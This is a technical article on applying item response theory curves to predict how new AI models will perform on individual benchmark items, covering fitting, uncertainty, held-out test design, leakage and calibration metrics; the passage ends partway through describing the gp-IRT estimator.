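# How well item response curves predict task success for new AI models

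## From past responses to a predicted probability

Item response theory (IRT) is a set of statistical methods for tests made up of many separately scored questions. Psychometricians, who specialize in mental measurement, developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, and testing agencies now use it for exams such as the Graduate Record Examination. It assumes that success on a question depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's characteristics, and that a record of who answered which questions correctly is enough to estimate both.

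Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied the same methods to artificial intelligence. AI models, mostly language models, take the place of the students, and benchmark items take the place of the test questions. A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a scoring rule; an item may be a multiple-choice question or a software bug to fix. Much of this work is descriptive. It sorts hard items from easy ones, or identifies those that separate strong models from weak ones. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) names explanation, not prediction, as the main use of the fitted curves. Prediction is more demanding because the curves must apply to a model that was not in the analysis, as in a forecast that next month's model has a 77% chance of solving a particular task.

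### The table of responses

The prediction starts from a table in which each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell is 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists dozens of such tables. The table for MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, has 48 models and 12,257 questions. The table for SWE-bench Verified, whose items are real issues reported in software projects, has 134 rows and 500 columns.

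Psychometricians are used to the opposite proportions, because human tests tend to have thousands of test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI evaluations have many more items and far fewer models. Everything an analyst learns about an item comes from its column of results, which may hold only fifty or a hundred passes and failures.

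In tests of agents, a row represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its attempts, so the estimated ability belongs to the pair. Tables can also have missing entries. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a growing set of programming problems, whose table of 72 models is only 88.8% full because the older models were tested only on the earlier problems. Newer models tend to be more capable, so the missing entries are not random.

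### The item curves

The usual curves all start from the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. Its input x is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so x = 0 means even odds, or a probability of one half, and x = 1.2 means odds of about 3.3 to 1.

The one-parameter curve (1PL), also called the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, is

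P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability that the model solves the item, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and when they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. All items have the same curve, shifted left or right. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses this form to predict whether coding agents will succeed on individual tasks.

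The two-parameter curve (2PL) lets the steepness vary as well:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The new symbol a is the item's discrimination, normally a positive number. The slope at the steepest point is a/4, so when a is large, a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. Letting a vary between items seems worthwhile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted curves to eight safety benchmarks across up to 192 language models and found that discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark. Statistical tests rejected equal discriminations on all eight.

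Multiple-choice questions bring in guessing. The three-parameter curve (3PL) adds a floor c, the success rate of a model with next to no ability:

P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

With four answer options, c might be about 0.25, and the probability at θ = b is (1 + c)/2 instead of one half. A fourth parameter, γ, can lower the upper limit of the curve from 1, giving P = c + (γ − c) σ(a(θ − b)). This allows for slips by even the strongest test-taker. Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, trace the four-parameter model to Barton and Lord, who in 1981 rescored thousands of students with γ at 0.99 and 0.98 and judged the changes too small to matter in practice. The upper limit may matter more for AI models that score near a benchmark's maximum.

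Adding parameters to a curve nearly always improves its fit to the recorded responses, but a better fit doesn't prove that it predicts better. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, found that the fit improved from one to two to three parameters in most of their data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared curves using two standard criteria that penalise each extra parameter. Under one criterion, adding a guessing floor improved the score on a single benchmark, and adding an upper limit improved it on none. Under the other, no curve with more parameters than the 2PL ever scored best. Their items were mostly open requests that left little room for guessing, so the results could well differ on a multiple-choice benchmark.

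### Making a prediction

Suppose somebody wants to predict which of a benchmark's items a new model will solve, without running it on every item. The new model is the target model, and the models already in the table are the source models.

The first step is item fitting, which means finding the values of a and b (and c, where the curve has one) that best account for the source models' passes and failures. The source models' abilities are also unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them from the same table of results. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a classic method. The analyst starts with guessed abilities, estimates the item curves as if the guesses were right, re-estimates the abilities from those curves, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts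 commonly set it so that ability has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the source models. An ability of 1.5 then means 1.5 standard deviations above the average source model.

When the table of responses is small, some estimates can grow without limit. If all the abler source models pass an item and all the others fail it, a steeper curve always fits better, so a has no finite best value. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues limit such values with priors, which are assumptions built into the fit about which values are plausible. To check the effect, they split their models into halves, fitted each half separately, and measured how much of the discrimination of the 25 steepest items in one half remained in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, 28% remained without the priors and 68% with them. So even with priors, about a third of the apparent steepness was due to which models happened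 to be in the half.

Next the target model attempts a few of the items. Its estimated ability is the θ that makes the observed pattern of passes and failures most probable. With the item curves held fixed, this is the θ that maximizes the product of P for every pass and 1 − P for every failure. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, do this with about 100 chosen items per benchmark, and *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses the same method. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, add a prior on ability and use 2PL curves fitted on 102 language models.

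The curves also determine how precise the estimate of θ is. Under the 2PL, each attempted item contributes a²P(1 − P) of statistical information, and the standard error of θ is roughly one over the square root of the total. An item contributes most when the model has an even chance of solving it and almost nothing when success or failure is nearly certain. Ten items with a = 1.2 and P around 0.77 give a standard error of about 0.6, and a hundred such items give about 0.2.

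Finally, the analyst uses each remaining item's curve to find the target model's chance of success on that item. For example, if an item has discrimination 1.2 and difficulty 0.5, and the target model's estimated ability is 1.5, its chance of success is σ(1.2 × (1.5 − 0.5)) = σ(1.2), or about 0.77. On the same item, a model of ability 0.5 would have a 0.5 chance, and a model of ability −0.5 would have a chance of about 0.23. If the item were multiple-choice with c = 0.25, the target model's chance would rise from 0.77 to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.77, or about 0.83.

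To predict a whole benchmark score, Maia Polo and colleagues add the actual results on the attempted items to the predicted probabilities for the rest, then divide by the total number of items. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions, 100 attempted items are less than 1% of the total, so nearly all of the estimate comes from the curves. The researchers warn that the estimate will be less accurate if the curves have the wrong form.

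### What the prediction leans on

The method summarizes a target model's ability as one number, so its predictions depend on one number being enough. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that under the 2PL, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. The 2PL therefore can't represent a model that beats its rival at algebra but loses to it at history. Across eight safety benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single underlying factor explained 47% of the variance in ability, and three factors explained 77%. Their suite is deliberately mixed, with some benchmarks that reward refusing requests and one that rewards answering them, so a benchmark on a single subject may come closer to one scale.

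Maia Polo and colleagues give every model several abilities and every item a weight on each. Hofmann and colleagues also tried several abilities, as well as a single scale across all six of their benchmarks, but got better results with a separate single scale for each benchmark. Which choice is better probably depends on the items and on how many source models are available to estimate the extra abilities and weights.

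The recipe also assumes that results on different items are independent given ability, which psychometricians call local independence. Once θ is known, passing one item should give no further information about the next. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* lists familiar ways to violate this assumption, such as asking several questions about one reading passage or sharing a prompt template. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that items can be dependent even if a language model doesn't remember one question when it answers the next, because both items can depend on a common factor that the ability score leaves out. This dependence mostly harms precision. Ten questions about one passage might provide only as much evidence as four independent questions, yet the standard error above counts all ten in full.

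The strongest assumption in prediction is that the curves hold for AI models that weren't used to fit them. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that the Rasch model lets one estimate an AI model's ability from any subset of the fitted items, and an item's difficulty from any sample of AI models. This holds only if the Rasch model fits the data. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo stress that difficulty, discrimination and ability all depend on the population of systems used to estimate them, and may change when that population does.

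Dhar and colleagues fitted curves separately to translations of the same school mathematics problems in 11 languages, using 102 models. They then measured how closely the item rankings agreed across languages, on a scale where 1 is identical order and values near 0 are chance. Under the 2PL, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, the steepness of an item's curve. When they refitted the curves within single languages on separate halves of the model pool, the rankings agreed strongly, so noise in the fit is not the main cause of the differences between languages. The study varied the items rather than the models, so it doesn't directly test prediction for new models, but it suggests that an item's discrimination is less stable than its difficulty. Checking whether a given set of curves applies to new models requires testing it on models held out of the fit.

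### Averaging over the uncertainty

Estimated abilities and difficulties contain error, and putting them straight into the curve ignores that error, which makes the predicted probabilities overconfident. In the worked example, log-odds of 1.2 give a success probability of 0.77. If the true log-odds were equally likely to be 2.4 or 0, the probability would be 0.92 or 0.50, which average to 0.71. The average is lower because the curve flattens towards the top, so an upward error adds less to the probability than an equal downward error removes. Below one half, the effect reverses and averaging raises the probability. Accounting for uncertainty therefore moves predictions towards one half or, on an item with a guessing floor c, towards (1 + c)/2.

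Psychometricians have long known this. Mislevy, Wingersky and Sheehan (1994), in *Dealing with Uncertainty about Item Parameters*, call the averaged curve an expected response function and observe that it is generally flatter than the curve drawn from the best estimates. They give an exact result for the cumulative normal curve, which is very similar to the logistic. If a is known and the error in b is normal with standard deviation s_b, the averaged curve keeps its location and its discrimination drops from a to 1/√(1/a² + s_b²).

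Ignoring the error in the item parameters also makes abilities look too certain. Mislevy and colleagues cite a 1990 finding by Tsutakawa and Johnson that, with three-parameter curves fitted on 400 test-takers, doing so understated the uncertainty about ability by more than 40% on average. Most AI tables have far fewer than 400 rows. Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, add that the problem is worst at extreme abilities, and that it grows when a procedure picks items for their high discrimination, because it then tends to pick items whose discrimination the fit has overestimated. The adaptive method of Hofmann and colleagues may have the same problem, because it chooses items by information, which rises with the square of the discrimination, a.

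For the logistic curve the average has no exact formula, but there is a handy approximation. Let d be the estimated gap between ability and difficulty, and s the standard error of that gap. Then

P ≈ σ(d / √(1 + πs²/8))

This formula is for the Rasch curve. The 2PL version multiplies both d and s by a. If the errors in the ability and difficulty estimates are independent, the squared standard error of the gap is the sum of the two estimates' squared standard errors.

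*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, derives the formula by approximating the logistic with the cumulative normal curve, Φ. At its centre, the logistic has slope 1/4 and Φ(λx) has slope λ/√(2π). Setting these equal gives λ² = π/8, the constant in the formula. Averaging Φ(λx) over a normal error gives exactly Φ(λd/√(1 + λ²s²)), and converting Φ back to a logistic gives the formula. *TACC* (2026) credits the matching of the two curves to MacKay in 1992 and Bishop in 2006.

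The correction is small in the middle of the scale but matters much more near the ends. If the ability in the worked example has a standard error of 0.6, as it does after ten items, and the difficulty is known exactly, the predicted probability of success falls from 0.77 to 0.75. At log-odds of 4, the plain curve gives a 1.8% chance of failure. If those log-odds have a standard error of 2, the approximation gives 7.6%, over four times as much.

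The approximation introduces some error. According to *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021), the logistic and its matching normal curve never differ by more than 0.02. The derivation swaps one for the other twice, so the total error cannot exceed 0.04. It is usually smaller, and *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) reports that the second swap improves the result in practice. But even a small error matters where failures are rare. In the case just given, the approximation gives a 7.6% chance of failure, while numerical averaging gives 6.8%. When such differences matter, one can draw a few thousand plausible values of the gap and average the curve over them.

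All of this covers only estimation error within the chosen curve. If the target model does not follow that curve, s will not reflect the mismatch.

### Two meanings of calibration

Psychometricians "calibrate" a test by estimating its item parameters. Mislevy and colleagues use "calibration sample" for the examinees whose answers determine the curves, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use "calibration set" for the 75% of models on which they fit theirs, and Fink and colleagues use "calibration error" for error in a and b. Forecasters call predictions well calibrated if tasks are solved about as often as predicted, for example if about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance are solved. A benchmark can have items that are carefully calibrated in the psychometric sense and still produce badly calibrated forecasts for a new model. From here on, "item fitting" means estimating the curves, and "calibration"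 means only the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

### New models and new tasks

The difficulty of a prediction depends on what is new about the case. If a new target model's ability falls within the range of the source models, the prediction is an interpolation, because the items already have responses from both weaker and stronger models.

If the target model is stronger than every source model, the prediction is an extrapolation. The formula extends the curves to abilities at which there are no observations. The items that would best measure such a model are ones that few or no source models solved.

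The task may also be new. If no model has attempted it, its column in the table is empty and it has no curve, so any estimate of its difficulty has to come from something other than responses, such as the task's text. Someone who asks whether next year's model will manage a job that no model has tried has to deal with both a stronger model and a new task.

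## Designing a test of the predictions

An analyst can test the curves on models that already have results. The analyst usually hides part of the response table, fits the curves to the rest, and compares their predictions with the hidden results. How well this test shows what to expect for a new model depends on which part the analyst hides and how they score the predictions.

### What to hide

An analyst can hide single cells, whole rows (models) or whole columns (items), and each choice imitates a different situation.

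| Hidden results | What the test can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Random cells | Whether the curves describe the models and items in the table, and how well they fill its gaps | Accuracy for a model outside the table |
| Random models | Accuracy for a new model that resembles the source models | Accuracy for stronger or unfamiliar kinds of model |
| A whole model family or developer | Whether the predictions still work without close relatives in the fit | Accuracy for stronger models, unless that family is the strongest |
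| Models released after a date | Accuracy for the models that actually came next | Why an error arose, since newer models differ in several ways at once |
| The strongest models | Accuracy beyond the fitted range of ability | Accuracy at a larger distance than the one tested |
| Some tasks of a benchmark | Whether estimated difficulties work for new tasks of the same kind | Accuracy for other kinds of task, or for new models |
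| A whole benchmark | Whether estimated difficulties carry over to a different set of tasks | Accuracy for new models, if the same models also appear in the fit |
| The strongest models and some tasks together | Accuracy when model and task are both new | Whether the model or the task caused an error |

Hiding cells at random is the easiest test to set up, but it shows little about how well the curves predict a new model's results. If an analyst hides a random tenth of the cells in the MMLU-Pro table, each of the 48 models still has about 11,000 results in the fit, enough to estimate its ability almost exactly. A real new model has results only on the few items it attempts. The tested models have also helped to set the item curves, and because even the strongest of them is in the fit, no prediction goes beyond the fitted range. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every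 Eval*, predict whole benchmark scores rather than results on single items, but they raise the same objection to their own main experiments and add a separate test on newly released models.

Random cells are still useful for other purposes. *Regularized Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Latent Space Item Response Models* uses them to choose between versions of a model, and *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats filling in missing scores as a separate task from scoring a model from a few responses. A similar distinction applies to statistical criteria that analysts compute without hiding any data. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh, 2018) contrasts conditional likelihoods, which take each test-taker's ability as given, with marginal likelihoods, which average over abilities. A criterion based on conditional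 likelihoods assesses predictions of new responses from the same test-takers, so it has the same limitation as random cells.

Biologists have run into the same problem when predicting which drugs act on which proteins, using tables with drugs as rows and proteins as columns. *A unified solution for different scenarios of predicting drug-target interactions* distinguishes tests that hide individual cells, whole rows, whole columns, or cells whose row and column are both missing from the fit, and warns that the wrong choice can give over-optimistic results. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* gives the same warning about ordinary cross-validation, which hides a different random part of the data each time. These warnings don't seem to have had much effect. *Graph-Based Machine Learning for Predicting Drug–Drug Interactions* reviews 60 studies,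 and 57 of them do not discuss leakage, where information from the hidden data gets into the fit.

Hiding whole models at random is a fairer test. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, hide a random quarter of the models, let each hidden model attempt 50 items, and repeat this 100 times. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) makes 20 random partitions, each with 55 models in the fit and 10 in the test. However, the hidden models come from the same pool as the source models, so the test is almost entirely interpolation. If an analyst hides 12 of 48 models at random, a given hidden model has only a 1 in 37 chance of being stronger than all 36 source models.

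To test extrapolation, the analyst has to hold out the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues do this in a second experiment in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026). They test on the top 30% of models and draw source models from either the bottom 70% or the bottom 50%. Stopping at 50% leaves a gap between the strongest source model and the weakest target model, so comparing the two versions gives some idea of how fast accuracy falls as the gap widens.

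Picking the strongest models by their scores on the test items is risky. On 100 items, a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so the top scorers will tend to be models that were lucky, and the curves will seem to underpredict them. Ranking the models by a different measure avoids this. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how fine-tuned models will misbehave, holds out the five of its 17 models that score highest on a separate capability index. It also holds out some of the fine-tuning datasets, so every test case combines a new model with a new dataset.

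A cutoff by release date comes closest to real use. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict each of 27 target models using only models released before it. They leave out very early releases, which have too few predecessors, and the latest ones, for which the fit would include almost the whole table. They also fixed the period before looking at any errors, so they could not choose one that made the method look better. Developers release small, cheap models as well as stronger ones, so a date cutoff usually mixes interpolation with extrapolation, and it is better to report the two separately. Newer models may also have seen the benchmark's items in training, which would raise their scores in a way that item curves don't account for.

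To test predictions for new tasks, the analyst hides some tasks (columns of the data) when fitting the curves. *Agent psychometrics* hides random tasks in one experiment and a whole benchmark in another. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* hides a set of tasks and calls the result "extrapolation", which here refers to new tasks rather than stronger models. Good predictions on hidden tasks don't show that the curves work for new models if the tested models were also used to fit the curves.

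### Leaks that flatter the result

Even with a sensible split, information can leak into the test, often because the analyst scores predictions on the same items used to estimate the target model's ability. Under the Rasch curve, the most probable ability is the one at which the predicted probabilities on the attempted items add up to the number solved. If a model solves 31 of 50 items, its predictions for those items sum to 31, however bad the curves are. The analyst should therefore use one part of each target model's results to estimate its ability and the other to score the predictions.

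A milder version of this leak affects whole-benchmark scores. Maia Polo and colleagues include the actual results on attempted items in their estimate, which is reasonable for someone who only wants the score. But if the target model has attempted 100 of 500 items, a fifth of the score is already known, and the error on the whole benchmark is four-fifths of the error on the remaining 400 items. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each score they reveal as a prediction with zero error. They reveal up to ten scores for models that may have little more than 20, so nearly half the errors can be zero before anything is predicted. The median error then falls as they reveal more scores, even if the predictions for the hidden ones get no better.

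Including target models when fitting the item parameters also leaks information. One target model among fifty probably has little effect on most items, but it can have a large effect on an item that only the target, as the strongest model, has solved. Including the target places that item's estimated difficulty near the target's ability, whereas leaving it out means no model has solved the item, so the responses set no upper limit on its difficulty. The leak therefore does the most damage in tests of extrapolation, where the result depends on such items.

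Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, keep the item difficulties fixed when they place a new model on the scale, so the new model's responses cannot change them. Target models' responses can also influence the predictions through earlier decisions, such as which items to drop as faulty or which form of curve to use. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) partly prevents this by using only the source models' responses for both item selection and fitting. Some studies include the target models deliberately. *Agent psychometrics* fits an "oracle" curve to all the data, including the hidden responses, so its score is an upper bound on what the method could achieve rather than a forecast.

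The third leak comes from near-copies. Leaderboards often list one model several times, with different amounts of reasoning, different prompts or slight retraining. If one version is used to fit the curves and another to test them, the analyst is mostly predicting a model from itself. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one row per model for this reason. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of 16 base models, using different sampling settings, which control how random the output is. They also refitted their curves on the 16 base models alone. A random split of the 61 configurations would almost certainly put versions of the same model on both sides.

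Agents have a less obvious form of this problem. In the test of "new agents" in *Agent psychometrics*, each hidden agent combines a language model and a scaffold that both appear in the fit, though not together. The paper states that the method cannot handle an entirely new language model or scaffold, so the test only measures predictions for new combinations. A test of predictions for a new language model would need to hide every agent built on the same language model.

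How many related models to leave out of the fit depends on the intended use. A developer who wants to predict a small update to an existing model can reasonably keep the earlier version in the fit. Someone who wants to predict the first model from a new developer should leave out a whole model family at a time. In both cases, it helps to measure how different the target models are from the source models used in the fit. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt do this by computing how closely each target model's answers match those of the source models.

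### How to score the probabilities

Before choosing a measure, the analyst has to decide whether the prediction is for a single attempt or for a task scored over several attempts. *Agent psychometrics* counts a task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, as solved if at least half the attempts succeed. This rule makes the probabilities more extreme than those for single attempts. A model with a 0.6 chance on each of five independent attempts has a 0.68 chance of succeeding on at least three, and a 0.9 chance becomes 0.99. A predictor that is well calibrated for single attempts is therefore badly calibrated for whether the task counts as solved, and vice versa.

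Repeated attempts are more useful if the analyst records how many succeed. Wang and colleagues run 40 trials for every pair of model and item, which gives each success rate a standard error of at most 0.08, so they can distinguish a wrong curve from chance on a single item. With one attempt per item, the analyst can't tell whether an individual prediction of 0.7 was right and can only check groups of predictions.

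In the formulas below, p_i is the predicted probability that response i passes, y_i is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and n is the number of responses.

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, shows the groups directly. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes the usual recipe: sort the predictions, divide them into ten equal groups, and plot each group's observed success rate, ȳ_k, against its average prediction, p̄_k. Both are plain averages over the n_k responses in group k:

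ȳ_k = (1/n_k) Σ y_i and p̄_k = (1/n_k) Σ p_i

If the predictions are well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. The diagram shows where on the scale the errors are, which no single number does, but opposite errors within one group cancel out and don't appear. A precise curve also needs a lot of data. *Calibration*, a guide for medical researchers (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it. By that standard, a model that solves 95% of items would have to attempt 4,000 to produce 200 failures, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 items.

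The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_k/n) |ȳ_k − p̄_k|

ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It also depends on how predictions are grouped, and with few responses, chance alone can push it well above zero. If 100 predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fall into ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated predictor gets an ECE of about 0.10. With 10,000 predictions, that falls to about 0.01. A low ECE also doesn't make predictions useful. Predicting 0.7 for every item on a benchmark where the model solves 70% gives an ECE of zero but doesn't show which items the model will solve.

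The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Log loss uses logarithms instead, and punishes confident mistakes much more:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y_i ln p_i + (1 − y_i) ln(1 − p_i)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. If the model fails an item it had a predicted 0.99 chance of passing, the item adds 0.98 to the Brier sum and 4.6 to the log-loss sum. At 0.999, it adds 0.998 and 6.9, and at exactly 1, it makes log loss infinite. The Brier score therefore barely differs between failed predictions of 99% and 99.9%, while log loss can depend heavily on a few items, some of which may have a wrong answer key.

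Both scores are proper, meaning that the correct probabilities get the best expected score (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). A proper score combines calibration with the ability to tell items apart, so you can't tell from a poor score which of the two is at fault. The score also depends on the benchmark. Predicting 0.95 for every item gives a Brier score of 0.0475 if the model solves 95% of them, while predicting 0.7 for every item gives 0.21 if it solves 70%, although neither forecast distinguishes between items. The score therefore needs a baseline, and for a new model the natural one is each item's success rate among the source models.

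The calibration intercept and slope describe the kind of miscalibration. The analyst fits a straight line that relates the actual log-odds of success to the predicted log-odds, in a form that *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* writes as

logit Pr(y_i = 1) = α + β logit(p_i)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Perfect calibration gives α = 0 and β = 1. If β is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues give the example of a heart-disease model that had a slope of 0.63 on new patients. With that slope and an intercept of zero, a prediction of 0.90 would correspond to an actual rate of about 0.80, and a prediction of 0.10 to about 0.20. To measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall, it is best to fix β at 1 and fit α alone. A negative α then means that the predictions are too high.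 When both vary, α is the actual log-odds where the prediction is 0.5, which is a different quantity.

These two numbers can help locate faults in predictions from item curves. An ability estimate that is too high makes α negative, and curves that are too steep push β below 1. But α and β describe only a straight line, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 don't guarantee a calibration curve near the diagonal. Predictions could be accurate for most items and still be wrong near the ceiling.

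### Why AUC is not enough

Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting one half:

AUC = Pr(p_success > p_failure) + ½ Pr(p_success = p_failure)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Agent psychometrics* uses AUC as its main measure, and Zhang, Patel and colleagues use it to validate their curves.

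AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, though even the patients at highest risk would then seem safe. The problem is particularly clear with Rasch curves, which rank the items for a single target model by difficulty, regardless of the model's ability. If the true ability is −1.5 and the analyst estimates 1.5, an item of difficulty 0.5 gets a predicted chance of success of 0.73 instead of 0.12, but the AUC for that model is the same as with the correct ability.

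Predictions with a higher AUC can be worse to act on. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two models of heart-disease risk that researchers tested on two million British patients. The first had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The second had an AUC of 0.776 but overestimated the risk, so with the usual 20% threshold it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the first. AUC is a reasonable choice if the goal is only to rank tasks by difficulty, but checking whether an AI model solves about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success requires one of the other measures.

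### Errors that cancel

Studies of benchmark prediction usually report benchmark-score error. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt call it the estimation gap and average it over the target models:

Benchmark-score error = (1/T) Σ |actual score − predicted score|

where T is the number of target models. This measures what it is meant to measure, but a perfect result is compatible with bad probabilities for individual items.

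Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items. The curves give the target model a 0.9 chance of solving each item in one half and a 0.5 chance for each item in the other, so the predicted total is 450 + 250 = 700. The model solves 350 items in each half, so the actual total is also 700 and the benchmark-score error is zero. But the predicted chance in each half is 0.2 away from the observed success rate of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.2.

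The other measures reflect different parts of this failure. The Brier score is 0.25, the same as for predicting 0.5 on every item and worse than the 0.21 for predicting 0.7 every time. The AUC is 0.5 because the predictions don't separate successes from failures. The calibration slope is 0, when it should be 1. But the predictions are right on average, so the intercept with the slope fixed at 1 is 0, as it should be, and an ECE computed with a single group would also be 0. Curves that are too steep produce milder errors of the same kind, with predictions too high on the easy items and too low on the hard ones.

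Errors can also cancel between models. Suppose the curves give two target models a 0.7 chance on every item, but one model solves 90% of the items and the other solves 50%. Their pooled success rate is 70%, which matches the prediction, so the ECE is zero. This time benchmark-score error reveals the problem, because each model's score is off by 20 points. It's therefore worth reporting both measures and, where there are enough items, drawing a separate reliability diagram for each target model.

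### Counting models as well as items

A test of one new model on a thousand items has a sample of only one model. If the analyst has overestimated that model's ability, the predictions for all thousand items will be too high together. Adding items would measure that error more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the method would make a similar error on the next model.

A rough formula makes the difference clear. Let τ be the standard deviation, across models, of the gap between actual and predicted scores that would remain with unlimited items. Let v be the variance of a single pass or failure around its probability. For M target models with n items each, the standard error of the average gap is about

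√(τ²/M + v/(Mn))

If τ = 0.05 and v = 0.2, testing one model on 1,000 items gives a standard error of 0.052, and raising the number of items to 10,000 only lowers it to 0.050. Testing ten models on 100 items each also produces 1,000 responses, but gives a standard error of 0.021. An analyst who treated the responses as independent would report 0.014 for either 1,000-response design.

The items matter too, because the target models usually attempt the same ones. If an item's fitted difficulty is too low, its predictions are too high for every model, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. A two-way bootstrap is a simple way to account for both models and items. The analyst draws random samples of target models and of items, both with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times to see how much the score varies. Near-copies of a model should enter or leave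 the sample together. For reliability diagrams, *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) instead uses random effects to let calibration differ between clusters of data, which here would be the target models.

Repeating a random split reduces the influence of any one split, but it can't replace adding more models. The 20 partitions in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* all draw on the same 65 models, and the 100 trials of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt reuse one pool for each benchmark. The spread between such repeats doesn't measure the uncertainty about a model from outside the pool. *Agent psychometrics* reports the spread over 20 random seeds for its main results, and confidence intervals from resampling 30 hidden agents for its test of adaptive item selection. Those intervals are closer to what someone with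 a new agent needs, although many of the 30 agents probably share a language model or a scaffold.

Tests of extrapolation tend to have the fewest target models, because only a few models can be the strongest. With five independent target models, a 95% interval for the average error extends about 2.8 standard errors to each side, instead of the usual 2, and the standard error is a rough estimate. A bootstrap over five models isn't reliable either. With so few, it is more informative to list each target model's error and how far its ability exceeds that of the strongest source model.

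## New models that resemble the old ones

Task success is easiest to predict from item curves when the new model comes from the same pool as the source models. Its ability then falls within their range, and the same items are probably hard for it. Most published tests cover this case, because most come from researchers who want to shorten a benchmark and who check the short version on models picked at random from a leaderboard. Their results therefore show about the best accuracy to expect from the curves.

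These researchers rarely check the probabilities for individual items. Most compare predicted benchmark scores with actual ones, and others measure the error in the estimated ability or compare rankings. None of these methods shows whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

### From a short test to a full score

The usual estimator comes from tinyBenchmarks, where Maia Polo and colleagues call it performance-IRT, or p-IRT. Suppose a benchmark has N items and the target model has attempted n of them. As described earlier, the predicted score averages the real results on those n items with the curves' probabilities for the other N − n:

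p-IRT score = (n/N) × R + (1 − n/N) × P̄

R is the success rate on the attempted items, and P̄ is the average predicted probability of success on the rest. If a model solves 62 of 100 attempted items on a 14,000-item benchmark, and its average predicted probability on the others is 0.66, its p-IRT score is 66.0%. The 100 real results affect the score mainly by determining the ability estimate.

If the item curves are exactly right, p-IRT approaches the best possible estimate as the model attempts more items. If the curves have the wrong form, the estimate is biased, and the bias remains until the model has attempted a large share of the benchmark. The success rate on a representative sample has little bias, but with only 100 items it can be several points off by chance.

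Generalized p-IRT, or gp-IRT, mixes the two:

gp-IRT score = λ × R_w + (1 − λ) × (p-IRT score)

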